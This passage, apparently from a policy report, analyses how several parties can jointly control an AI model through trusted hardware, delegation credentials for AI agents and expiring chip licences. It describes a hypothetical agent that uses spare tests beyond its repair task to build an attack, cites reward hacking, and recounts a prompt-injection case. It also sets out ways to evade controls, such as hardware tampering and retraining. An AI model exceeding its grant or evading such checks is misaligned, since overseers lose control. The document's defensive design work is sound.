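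Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working demonstration that the institute, a non-profit organisation, built with the start-up Mithril Security. In the demonstration, a custodian leases a model to a borrower, who runs it on its own premises but must not get the weights. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains the procedure:

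1. The custodian sends the borrower a server with a protected processor. The custodian also decides how many requests the borrower may make.
2. The server starts without a model and sends the custodian an attestation.
3. The custodian checks that the server has the right program and that the hardware isolates its memory. The two machines agree on an encryption key that the borrower can't read.
4. The custodian sends the encrypted model, which the server decrypts only inside the protected part.
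5. Before answering a request, the server asks the custodian's computer whether the borrower has any requests left. If not, the borrower must ask for more.
6. If the custodian shuts down its own computer, the server refuses all further requests.

The last step gives the custodian an off-switch that works even if someone cuts the connection, because the server needs permission each time. But a broken cable would also stop the model, perhaps halfway through a hospital repair.

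The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small model for reading chest X-rays, on Intel processors that are slow at running large models. The Future of Life Institute says the system isn't necessarily ready for real use, because it is slow and engineers would have to prevent attacks on the hardware. The demonstration shows that the steps work together, but one custodian has all the power, so it doesn't show shared control. The institute's own suggestion, that the United States lease models to its allies, is similarly one-sided.

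The procedure is fairly simple to adapt for several parties. Each party would check the attestation for itself and send its share of the key only if the fingerprint was correct. The protected program would rebuild the key from three shares, decrypt the weights, and count the parties' signed approvals before each run. This removes the main weakness of key sharing, since no party holds the decrypted weights. If the program never stores the key, three parties must send their shares again for each restart, as the hospital parties wanted after an emergency stop.

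The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program running inside it, which all four should inspect. People with physical access to a machine may also be able to defeat its protection by tampering with the hardware or taking measurements from it.

### Models that work only with everyone's permission

Another approach is to train the model to give good answers only to inputs that the parties have jointly authorised. Anyone could then hold a copy, but it would be useless without the others' help. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Learning with Multi-Party Perturbation Triggers for Secure Model Access*, tried this with image classifiers and five parties.

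Each party in turn shifts or stretches the picture in its own secret way and adds a faint pattern. The software then copies some of the distorted picture's fine detail into the original, which still looks almost unchanged to a person. During training, only pictures with all five marks have correct labels. Pictures with no marks have random labels, and pictures with forged marks have wrong ones.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, one protected network classified 93.3% of properly marked pictures correctly, against 93.1% for an unprotected version. On unmarked pictures it got only 0.56% right. This is a little worrying, because random guesses would be right 10% of the time. For the network to score far below that, its output must in some sense depend on the right answer, which suggests that the knowledge is still in the weights and someone could recover it.

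Zhang and colleagues also gave an attacker the secret marks of three of the five parties. With these marks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 15.08% for one network. This is above the 10% limit they claim for unauthorised inputs, but still far too low to be useful.

The more serious attack is to retrain the model until it no longer needs the marks. This is the obvious thing to try, since their attacker has a complete copy of the weights, but they report no test of it. Retraining might take less compute than in Martic and colleagues' experiments, where the thief had to replace a whole layer. The design also gives each of the five parties a veto. A three-of-four version might train the model to accept the marks of any three parties, but the experiments didn't cover that or language models.

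*OML* (Cheng, 2025), which stands for "open, monetisable and loyal", sets a similar goal for models that a company publishes for users to run on their own computers. Each input would need the owner's permission before the model gave a useful answer. Simply adding a permission check to the software fails, because a user can delete it. The designer has to tie the check so closely to the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model.

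Cheng considers several ways to stop any one party from running a model alone. Making the code deliberately confusing only delays a skilled attacker. Homomorphic encryption is more secure but makes the model about 1,000 times slower. Protected hardware is faster, and Cheng's objection that AI chips with this feature are not on sale was out of date, since the Future of Life Institute had already listed Nvidia's H100 as one in 2023. Cheng also suggests keeping a small but essential part of the calculation under the owner's control and letting users run the rest. Several parties could hold that small part jointly through secure multi-party computation, which would add much less overhead than protecting the whole model that way.

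The version that works today, OML 1.0, does not require users to get permission in advance. Instead, the owner trains secret questions and unusual answers into the model and later uses them to recognise a stolen copy. Researchers put 24,576 such pairs into an 8-billion-parameter model without making it noticeably worse. This may help a company sue someone who hasn't paid, but it would do very little for the hospital parties, who would learn of the theft only after the thief had used the model to attack a hospital.

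Cheng also explains that no permission system can be perfect, because someone who gets unlimited authorised answers can use them to train a copy of the model. This applies to every technique in this section, since even a perfectly hidden model gives answers. The parties should therefore limit how many answers anyone can collect.

### Who checks an attestation from another country

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the organisation behind the signing key. If the chip's manufacturer is based in A's territory, A might be able to force it to sign a false statement, and B and C would still see a valid signature. A could also host the data centre, which would give it physical access to the chips.

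In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. The hospital parties need protection from such a state. Ansari notes that governments acting together could set up shared certification authorities and recognise one another's certificates, which no country can do alone.

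A shared authority for four parties could start by only keeping a list of approved programs and chip versions. It would have to update the list whenever the manufacturer changed the chip's internal software, since that also changes the attestation. Each party should still check every attestation on its own computer. If the authority did all the checking, whoever controlled it could approve a false program for everyone.

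The parties could also buy the chips without telling the manufacturer what they are for, and each party could pick a few at random to take apart. This makes it harder to supply a specially weakened chip, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in all the manufacturer's chips. Using chips from manufacturers in two rival countries, and releasing the key only after chips from both attest, would reduce this risk, but a suitable second manufacturer may not exist.

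### A choice for the hospital network

| Technique | What it hides, and from whom | Cost | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the key | The stored weights, from any two parties and from thieves | Almost none | Whoever decrypts the weights to run them |
| Splitting the model | One piece of the weights, from any two parties | Little extra computing, but constant traffic | That rebuilding the missing piece is too expensive |
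| Secure multi-party computation | The weights, from any two parties, even during use | Minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | That no three parties collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | The weights or the requests, from the data centre | Roughly 1,000 times slower or worse | The holders of the key shares |
| Trusted execution environment | The weights in use, from the machine's owner | Low compared with the cryptographic methods | The manufacturer, the program and the building's guards |
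| Jointly activated model | Good answers, from anyone without all the marks | Extra training | That nobody can retrain the model to work without the marks |

The hospital parties should combine key sharing with a trusted execution environment. D would encrypt the weights under a jointly generated key, with the other three watching, and delete its own copies. The contractor's data centre would store the encrypted file. Once three parties had checked the attestation and sent their key shares, the program inside the trusted environment would decrypt the weights and enforce the vote on each run. Keeping one usable copy instead of four would also cut the risk of theft from 7.8% to 2%, on the invented figures used earlier.

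Under this arrangement, two parties who ignore the voting rule have only an encrypted file and two key shares that can't decrypt it. However, a single party could take everything, whatever the voting rule, if it got into the building and defeated the chip's protection while the model was running. The parties should therefore put the data centre in the country they consider least likely to seize it, and post guards from all four parties at the door. This would be a better use of their money than a more elaborate way of dividing the key.

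If no host country is acceptable to all the parties, they could split the model between data centres in two countries and protect both sites in the same way. Every token would have to travel between the sites, which would slow the model. A government that seized one site would still have to rebuild the missing part, and on Martic and colleagues' figures this might take a third as much training as the original model, or much less.

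## Limiting authority to a task

Divided keys and protected chips can stop two parties from starting the hospital model, but they don't limit what it does once three parties have started it. An order such as "repair the pharmacy network" leaves the model to choose which machines to examine, which programs to use and what to change. An AI system that acts through other software is called an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "task grant" for the part of a user's authority that an agent receives under stated conditions. A grant is enforceable only if it is specific enough for a program to check each action against it.

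### Writing the grant

The parties can't list the repairs before anyone has found the flaws. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and asking for more authority once the agent knows what it needs. In one of B's hospitals, a first grant could let the agent scan the 40 machines of the pharmacy network without changing anything. Suppose it finds flaws on six of them. B then drafts a second grant, and three of the four parties approve it:

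| Term | Repair grant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Repair flaws 1 to 6 (numbers only, since the other parties may not read the details) |
| Holder | The head of the hospital's security team |
| Permitted actions | Reading settings, testing flaws and repairs on copies of the machines, installing repairs that pass |
| Named resources | Six machines, a test copy of each, and B's store for reports, all by network address |
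| Conditions | A backup less than 24 hours old, and a test copy that still works after the repair |
| Volume limits | 500 tests and eight installations in total, with one machine out of service at a time |
| Fresh approval | B's duty officer must confirm any change to the machine that dispenses medicines |
| Prohibited | Contacting any other address, creating user accounts |
| Delegation | At most two further steps |
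| End | 72 hours after the third approval |

An agent that rents computers or buys software would also need a spending limit.

The duty officer can release only actions that the grant already covers. Adding a seventh machine would require a new grant from three parties, and adding a new kind of use would require all four, because it changes the list of permitted uses. To decide sensibly, the officer needs to see the machine, the exact change and what prompted the request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a prompt reading only "Allow this action?" doesn't show people what authority they are delegating, and that people who get too many requests approve them mechanically.

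The agent should know what the grant permits before it makes a plan. It could test a repair on the copies or upload the hospital's settings to an outside testing service. Both plans might produce the same repair, but the second needs permission to disclose the settings. If the agent plans first and then asks for whatever permission the plan requires, the officer may never learn that a less intrusive plan existed.

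### Passing authority down a chain

The head of security delegates the work by authorising a coordinating agent, which in turn authorises a testing agent and two installing agents. At each step, the person or agent may pass on no more authority than they have. The testing agent might get the six copies but no right to install anything. If the coordinator mistakenly gives an installing agent all 40 machines, that agent can still reach only six, because its actions must also satisfy the terms of every authorisation above its own.

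The first link is also limited, because nobody can delegate authority they don't have. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) includes this limit in its definition for online accounts, under which a user's agent may do only what the user could do by hand. Likewise, B can't authorise repairs in A's hospitals.

A credential, meaning a signed digital record of what its holder may do, can enforce the narrowing rule without a central office that approves each step. Macaroons, one of the designs that Surapani and colleagues review, work roughly like this:

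1. The issuer puts the grant's terms and a secret number into a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The issuer gives the holder the terms and the result, a short tag.
2. To pass on less authority, the holder adds a restriction, such as "test copies only", and puts the restriction and the tag into the function. The next agent gets the terms, the restriction and the new tag, but not the old tag.
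3. That agent can add restrictions in the same way. It can't remove one, because it would need the old tag and can't calculate it from the new one.
4. When an agent asks to act, the hospital's server repeats the whole calculation from the secret. It accepts the request only if the tags match and the action satisfies every restriction.

Anyone who checks a macaroon must know the secret and could use it to forge a grant, so macaroons are poorly suited to parties who distrust one another. A later design, the Biscuit token, uses digital signatures that anyone can check but only the key's holder can make. The hospital parties could divide the signing key as they divided the key to the weights, so that three of them must cooperate to issue a grant.

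Giving each agent less authority than the one that delegated to it doesn't limit what the agents can do in total. If the coordinator may make eight installations and lets each of the two installing agents make five, neither agent has more authority than the coordinator, but together they can make ten. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with a purchase, where two agents may each buy one item for a user who wanted only one. A shared counter prevents this by having each agent reserve an installation before starting it. Checking the counter and reserving must be one indivisible step, or two agents could both take the last installation.

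Retries cause a related problem. When an ordinary program gets no reply, it can repeat the request with the same reference number, and the server can recognise the duplicate. An AI agent may instead write a different repair. The server will treat this as new work, so the machine may end up with both repairs.

A limit can also be lost when one system passes a permission to another. The hospital's older machines may recognise only ordinary users and administrators. If the software turns the permission "install repair 4 on this machine" into an administrator's password, the machine will correctly accept the password and then let the agent do anything. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that the controls allow only effects that the approved grant permits. The hospital could meet this condition by giving the password only to a small installation program, never to the agent, and having that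 program accept only files that have passed B's tests.

### What the 2026 designs prove and test

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds delegation to an organisation's existing access rules. The software it describes keeps a map of people, agents and resources, with links such as "Bob delegates to agent 1". An agent may open a file only if a chain of valid delegations runs from a person who may open the file to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to.

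They distinguish six kinds of delegation: unconditional, limited to certain actions or resources, dependent on a condition, limited to a number of further steps, limited in time, and approved by several people. The hospital grant combines all but the first.

Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent gets access without such a chain and session, and that adding their rules leaves every person's own access unchanged. The proof covers only actions that go through the check. It also limits each agent only to the permissions of the person at the top of the chain, which is weaker than the narrowing rule. Suppose the head of security has access to two hospitals and the coordinator to only one. A sub-agent with a session in the second hospital would satisfy the proof's conditions, although it has access that the coordinator lacks. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of narrowing to later work. They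 also rely on another trusted program, which must count joint approvals before anyone records the delegation.

Their experiments tested the speed of checks on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 links and 1,000 operations per data set. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest case, the added rules made the average check take 2.2 times as long but raised the median by only 30%, so a minority of checks must have become much slower. The checks are fast enough for an agent that repairs hospital machines. The experiments give no evidence about how the rules hold up against an agent trying to get round them.

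The design also assumes one central authority that every agent can reach and everyone trusts. The hospital parties have no such authority, but they could run the checking program inside the trusted execution environment that already counts their votes, where each party can verify it.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to do without a central authority. Each agent creates its own identifier from a cryptographic key, so no office has to issue one. The agent's owner signs a credential that names the agent, the permission, and the start and end times. A ledger kept jointly by many computers stores the identifiers and carries out an action only if the credential covers it. In the paper's example, an owner lets a trading program make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days.

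They prove three theorems. One is that nobody can pose as a registered agent without its secret key, provided the signature method is sound. Another is that the ledger carries out an action if and only if the agent has a current, unrevoked delegation for it. This depends on the standard condition that fewer than a third of the ledger's computers are faulty or dishonest. If each hospital party ran one computer, the ledger would tolerate one cheating party out of four, but not the two that the three-of-four rule was supposed to withstand.

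The remaining theorem concerns an attacker who secretly replaces an agent's registered model while the agent is in use. The system would detect this by comparing the agent's behaviour with its past record. In the example, the trading program normally answers in 200 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 45, so an answer time of 280 raises an alarm. A swapped model that answered in 230 milliseconds would go undetected unless another measurement revealed it. Hardware attestation would suit the hospital parties better, because the chip reports directly which program it has loaded. Ramil and colleagues left such hardware out so that their system would run on any machine.

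The paper reports no implementation or experiment. It acknowledges that the proposed system can prove who is liable for an agent's actions but can't make that person pay, beyond any money locked up in advance. This is a serious limitation between governments, where no ordinary court can enforce a judgment.

Surapani and colleagues neither prove a theorem nor test a system. They reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements:

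- tracing every action to a person;
- making each delegation explicit;
- narrowing authority at every step;
- limiting what an agent can put together from many permitted actions;
- ending authority when it is no longer valid;
- checking each action independently of the model;
- keeping a record that nobody can secretly alter.

Two of them rated how well ten families of existing tools meet each requirement. Only two of the 70 ratings were "complete". Macaroons and similar credentials got one for narrowing, and sandboxes, which confine a program to certain files and connections, got the other for checking actions.

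Surapani and colleagues also rated an imagined workflow in which an agent in one organisation passes part of a task to an agent in another, with no shared identity system, vocabulary or log. The workflow failed all seven requirements. These ratings are judgements about published work, and they found no documented real case of such a workflow, but the lack of a shared vocabulary would probably affect the hospital parties. If A's software counts a backup server as a "critical machine" and B's doesn't, a credential limited to non-critical machines covers that server according to B's software but not A's. Listing the permitted machines by address avoids this problem.

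### An act that the grant permits and the task doesn't need

Software is good at blocking actions that involve something forbidden. Surapani and colleagues trace an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden instruction to email his salary details to a stranger. The system refuses to send the email because the user's request covered only reading a calendar. It doesn't have to recognise that the invitation is malicious. In the hospital, an intruder could leave a note in a settings file telling the agent to send him the list of flaws. Even if the note deceived the agent, the software would block the message because the intruder's address isn't in the grant.

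Now suppose the agent finishes its six repairs after 180 tests and uses the remaining 320 to turn flaw 4 into a fast, reliable attack on the test copy. The attack would also work on A's network, because A's hospitals use the same pharmacy software and haven't repaired it. A program that compares actions with the grant will allow every test, since each is a permitted action on a named machine, within the volume limit and before the deadline, even though the task was to repair B's network.

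The parties could add a rule that testing stops once a repair passes. This would block the extra tests but also some legitimate ones, because a careful engineer often keeps attacking a repair to see whether it holds. The same test can serve either purpose. Lowering the limit on the number of tests has the same drawback, because nobody knows beforehand how many a genuine repair needs.

None of the tools that Surapani and colleagues reviewed uses an agent's task to limit what the agent can accumulate. This was the only one of the seven requirements for which no family of tools scored better than "partial". The researchers point out that a sandbox can stop an agent from deleting a disk but can't determine whether the user's task calls for a particular email. A valid signature on the repair grant doesn't solve this problem either, because it proves that three parties approved the grant but not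 that they wanted everything it permits.

Moving the check doesn't fully solve this. A check close to the model can use the original request and the agent's earlier steps, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A check on the hospital's own machine is harder to bypass, but has little information beyond the credential and the requested change. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks together. That would stop more acts outside the grant, but someone would still have to judge the purpose of acts within it.

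### Why the model's obedience is not enough

A model that kept to the purpose of the grant would not build the attack. Developers train models to put their operators' instructions above any other text they read, and Surapani and colleagues accept that this makes unauthorised actions less common. They object to relying on training alone, because it makes obedience likely but can't guarantee it, and it leaves no record that somebody checked and allowed an action. Training also rewards whatever the developer measures, which may differ from what the developer wants. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey of AI agents that met the measured goal while defeating the intended one. If the hospital model were rewarded in training for finding flaws, it might keep looking for them on machines it has no permission to touch.

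Even rare disobedience would be a serious problem for the parties. If the hospital model left its scope in 1% of runs, independently each time, the chance of it doing so at least once in 200 runs would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would still be about 18%.

Independent checks would stop the runs in which the model tried to reach another network but not the 320 extra tests, so the parties should also limit what such tests can produce. They could keep the test copies on a network with no outside connection and wipe them at the end of the task. Only the finished repairs and a short report with fixed fields would leave that network. A could still see from the log of the model's actions, which every party may read, that testing continued long after the sixth repair had passed. It could then ask B for an explanation without learning the details of any flaw.

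## Authority that runs out on a date or after a set amount of computing

The repair grant in B's hospital ends automatically 72 hours after the third approval. The parties could instead have let it continue until they agreed to stop it. The choice matters most when they disagree, because whoever prefers the default then gets its way without persuading anyone.

### Who benefits when nobody can agree

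A substantive decision by the United Nations Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. In August 1990 the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq without an end date. Lifting them took a new decision, so a single permanent member could keep them in force indefinitely, a power the legal scholar David Caron called the "reverse veto". By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, but the United States and Britain did not, and most of the sanctions lasted until May 2003.

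If a measure ends on a fixed date unless the Council renews it, its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to find the nine votes, and any permanent member can end it with an ordinary veto. The UN's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so Russia can't lift them alone. But the panel of experts that monitored them needed renewal every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April, although thirteen of the Council's fifteen members had voted to keep it.

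The choice between an expiry date and an open-ended grant therefore depends on whether the parties worry more that a power will last too long or that they will lose it. The hospital parties have both worries. Their agreement already contains a reverse veto, which they probably haven't noticed, because all four must agree to change the list of permitted uses. If the list allows the model to attack test copies of hospital machines, and B, C and D come to think this too dangerous, A can keep the use on the list by refusing to remove it.

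They could fix this by making each permitted use expire after 60 days unless three parties renew it. Adding a use would still take four approvals, but any two parties could end one by not renewing it. Expiry matters less for the model's runs, because any party can already use the emergency stop, and restarting takes three approvals.

### Credentials that end by themselves

Within a task, software can renew authority much more often than governments can vote. The head of the hospital's security team has authority for 72 hours. She might give the coordinating agent a credential that lasts 24 hours, and the coordinator might give the testing agent one that lasts an hour. The testing agent requests a new one before the hour is up. If the coordinator stops renewing the credential, the testing agent loses its authority within the hour, even if nobody can reach it.

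No credential should outlast the one it came from. If the coordinator's credential ends at noon and the testing agent asks at 11:30 for another hour, the agent should get only 30 minutes. Without this rule, two agents could keep a task going forever by renewing each other's credentials.

Macaroons apply this rule automatically, because the testing agent can't remove the words "before noon on Wednesday" from its credential. If a central server instead issues a new credential to each agent, that server has to compare the dates.

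Renewing authority in short steps creates some practical problems. An agent with one-hour credentials needs at least 71 renewals to work for 72 hours, and if it waits until the last minute to renew, a brief network fault will stop it. It should renew after 30 minutes, which leaves another 30 for retries. The server also needs a clock that the agents can't change, because setting it back an hour would extend the credentials by an hour. The server should accept an action only if it can finish before the deadline. Otherwise, a ten-minute installation that starts two minutes before will run eight minutes over.

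The parties don't have to approve any of these renewals, because none of them can go past the 72 hours that three parties approved.

### Licences that let a chip work for a limited amount

An expired credential stops an agent only on servers that check credentials. Offline licensing puts the limit in the AI chip itself, which stops computing when it has no valid licence. It is "offline" because the chip can check the licence without contacting anyone. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip:

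1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to a regulator, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator writes a small file containing that number, a licence number and an allowance, and signs it with a secret key. The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature, checks that the licence is for this chip, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
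4. The chip records the licence number in protected memory, so that the owner can't use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter goes down as the chip runs.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. It does no more computing until it gets one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip's clock ticks whether or not the chip is busy, so a limit on cycles is close to a limit on running time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list other things the chip could count, including arithmetic operations, energy, and data moved to and from memory. They also suggest that a chip without a licence could slow down instead of halting.

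Petrie proposes that several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each licence, so that someone who steals one regulator's key can't forge licences. In the hospital case, the chips could accept a new licence only if three of the four parties had signed it, so the parties would in effect vote on each one.

Petrie estimates that the firmware version could be ready within a year of a manufacturer starting work, because public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 chip already has the security features it needs most. This version would still be vulnerable to direct attacks on the hardware, but Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable if the worry is that somebody will train a leading model, which takes thousands of chips. It is much less reassuring for the hospital parties,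 because a thief who already has the weights might need only a handful of chips to run the model.

Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing AI chips as "nascent". In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include chip licensing in a plan for pausing the training of very powerful models worldwide, but acknowledge that some of the plan's hardware measures are not ready to use.

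### How much computing to allow

The parties could license operations instead of clock cycles. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a one-day licence for one chip needs an allowance of about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. A one-day licence for 10,000 chips needs about 8.64 × 10²³.

The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Running 10,000 chips at full speed would reach that limit in about 28 hours, so one-day licences would be barely short enough to prevent a banned run.

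A limit on computing doesn't guarantee that authority ends by a particular date. Chips rarely run at top speed for long, and an allowance that lasts one day at top speed lasts two and a half days at 40% of it. A chip that is switched off uses none of its allowance, so someone could store it with unused licences and start it up two years later. To guarantee an end date, the chip also needs a clock that keeps time when the power is off and that its owner can't reset.

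The hospital parties should set both limits and let authority end at whichever comes first. Suppose they have 100 such chips and expect to use them at a quarter of full speed on average, so they set the total allowance at the 180-day figure of about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Anyone who ran the chips at full speed would use up the allowance in 45 days, and the other parties would see the counter falling four times faster than expected. But the counter would show them only how much computing the model had done, and the 320 extra tests that turned a flaw into an attack could easily fit within the allowance.

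### What stored licences do to the end date

Petrie's design lets a chip store several licences, because owners don't want a late signature to stop their chips. Each stored licence also delays the effect of refusing to sign. If the parties sign thirty one-day licences per chip at the start of a month and stop cooperating on day 10, the chips can run for another 20 days. With 10,000 chips, the remaining licences allow 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

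An owner who expects trouble can also stockpile licences by requesting them and leaving the chips idle. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after attestation shows that the chip has used its old ones. This would limit each chip's reserve to what the regulators allow.

The chip could instead produce a random number each time it starts and halt unless the regulator signs it. The owner can't collect signatures in advance, because nobody knows which number the chip will produce. However, the regulator then has to sign a new number at every start, which is inconvenient for a data centre with no outside connection.

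Very short licences may not work on existing chips. To prevent reuse, a chip should record each licence number in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of such memory. If a chip has 100 unused bits and each licence uses one, the licences must last at least 18 days on average for the chip to work for five years.

### Chips with rules that the parties can change

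Offline licensing enforces one rule: the chip halts when its allowance runs out. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let the parties enforce many rules and change them later. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a series of reports on the idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the two main components of a flexHEG.

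The guarantee processor is a small computer attached to the AI chip. It checks the chip's work against the current rules and can stop it. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the processor, so the owner can't hide work from it. The processor can have a simple, public design that every party can examine, which would be much harder with the AI chip itself.

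The secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering. A cheap enclosure shows inspectors whether someone has opened it. To control future use, the parties need one that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Otherwise a government that no longer cared about being caught could open the enclosures and use the chips freely.

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only when enough of the parties have signed them. The parties can require more signatures for replacing the whole set of rules, for example, than for adjusting a number within an agreed range. They can also change who may sign and how many signatures are needed.

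That last power is dangerous if the parties set its threshold too low. If any three of the four hospital parties could change any rule, A, B and C could remove D's key from the list of signers. They could also lower the threshold to two, and any two parties could then change any rule. Changing the threshold should therefore require all four parties, as the other changes to their assignments do.

### Rules with an expiry date

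If chip owners can choose when to install new rules, some will keep the old ones, especially if the new ones are stricter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that each version of the rules expire after a set period, such as three months. The chip would then lock until the owner installed the next version. Each new version would need every approver's signature.

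This means one approver could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign anything. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could do this to cripple the others. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current version, as with the hospital parties' permitted uses, while still requiring everyone's approval to replace the rules.

If too few can extend, there is a different danger. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules after a frightening discovery. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in a hidden data centre, where the chips would have no way of knowing that newer rules existed. With four approvers, the possibilities are:

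| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can extend them in secret | Who can lock every chip by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any one party | Only all four together |
| Two | Any two | Any three |
| Three | Any three | Any two |
| Four | Only all four together | Any one party |

Each extra signature makes secret extensions harder but blackmail easier, so no number of signatures solves both problems. As further protection against secret extensions, Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips attest to which version they are using, although a government might claim some were lost in transit. They also suggest that the devices holding the approvers' keys could number everything they sign and refuse to sign two versions for the same period.

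Alternatively, when the rules expire, the chip could fall back to a stricter permanent set instead of locking. The fallback rules might allow small computations but not the training of large models. A refusal to sign would then do less damage, and the approvers would gain less by threatening one. Aarne and Petrie consider such a fallback very hard to build into early versions. It also has a security drawback, because nobody could force owners to fix a flaw in the permanent rules.

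They also consider accepting the single veto, because advanced AI could affect everyone and so perhaps should be developed only while every major power consents. They think this would be more practical if the veto applied only to chips used for developing AI, so that a disagreement wouldn't also turn off systems that hospitals or power companies depend on.

### How far the hardware has come

When the reports appeared in April 2025, there was a prototype that measured a chip's power use but no complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a finished device, and meeting that date looks very unlikely.

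Their own estimates show why it was ambitious. Adding the components to every leading chip design would take one to four years, and the older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, controlled chips would have replaced the older ones sometime between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding separate components to existing chips would be faster, and Petrie and Aarne thought an enclosure that reveals tampering could be ready in one to three years. They put the cost of a major outside effort at $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large data centre.

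It is harder to predict whether anyone can build an enclosure that withstands a government. Companies sell small security processors with the highest official rating for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones, but it is unclear how well they would resist a government. AI chips also produce far more heat than these processors, and the enclosure has to let it out.

### Whether countries would accept such chips

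Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of AI chips, has objected that even allies may refuse chips with a remote off switch. The objection also applies to expiring licences, since a supplier can still turn the chips off, after a delay, by withholding the next licence. A country that ran its hospitals on such chips would have to consider what the supplier might demand during a trade dispute, and might well prefer slower chips that nobody else could turn off.

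Joint keys only partly solve this problem. If three of four governments have to sign each licence, A can no longer turn off B's chips by itself. But any two governments other than B can still do so by refusing to sign, which leaves only two signatures. B is safer than before only if it trusts the others not to combine against it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand individual vetoes over new rules, because a majority could otherwise combine against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that country. A veto over new rules would protect B from that, but wouldn't keep its chips running if the others let the old rules expire.

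Another argument for joint keys is that no government could abandon the agreement overnight, because its existing chips would still enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie value this but warn that if one side secretly learned to disable the controls, the other would remain bound by them and would lose time unlocking its own chips. They think an agreement in which the hardware only verifies compliance would probably be more stable, as long as the governments could detect cheating and respond quickly.

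Heim's objection seems strong enough to rule out foreign-controlled licences for most of a country's chips, unless the alternative is getting no chips at all. Petrie is considering that case when he suggests that licensing could allow sales that export controls would otherwise prohibit. The objection is much weaker against a shared data centre. If the other parties stop signing, B loses the use of the hospital model, which it never expected to control alone, but its own computers keep working.

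### How often to renew

Frequent renewal limits how long the system can continue after the parties stop agreeing, but each renewal could also fail by accident. Suppose the hospital mandate lasts 180 days and the parties renew it every 30, which takes five renewals. If each succeeds with probability 0.986, the figure calculated earlier for a proper request under the three-of-four rule, all five succeed with probability 0.986⁵, or about 93%. About 7% of such mandates would therefore lapse even though the parties meant to continue.

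| Time between renewals | Number of renewals | Chance of an unintended lapse | Longest the system can continue after agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0 | 0% | 180 days |
| 90 days | 1 | 1.4% | 90 days |
| 30 days | 5 | 7% | 30 days |
| 7 days | 25 | 30% | 7 days |
| 1 day | 179 | 92% | 1 day |

Requiring all four approvals would lower the chance of each renewal succeeding to 81.5%, and 64% of mandates with monthly renewals would lapse by accident. This is a good reason to make renewing a power easier than creating it.

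Holding the vote early is an even easier improvement. If the parties vote a week before the deadline, they can try again after a failure. Two independent attempts would both fail only 0.02% of the time, and the chance of a lapse over five renewals would drop from 7% to 0.1%. The attempts won't be fully independent, because an official who is ill on Monday may still be ill on Thursday. If half of failed votes fail again for the same reason, the chance of a lapse over five renewals is about 3.5%. Each party should therefore name a deputy who can sign.

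The parties can use different intervals for votes and chip licences. They could vote every 30 days and have their computers automatically sign one-day licences between votes. A party that changed its mind could tell its computer to stop signing. If two parties did so, the chips would halt when their last licences ran out, and no one would need to call a meeting.

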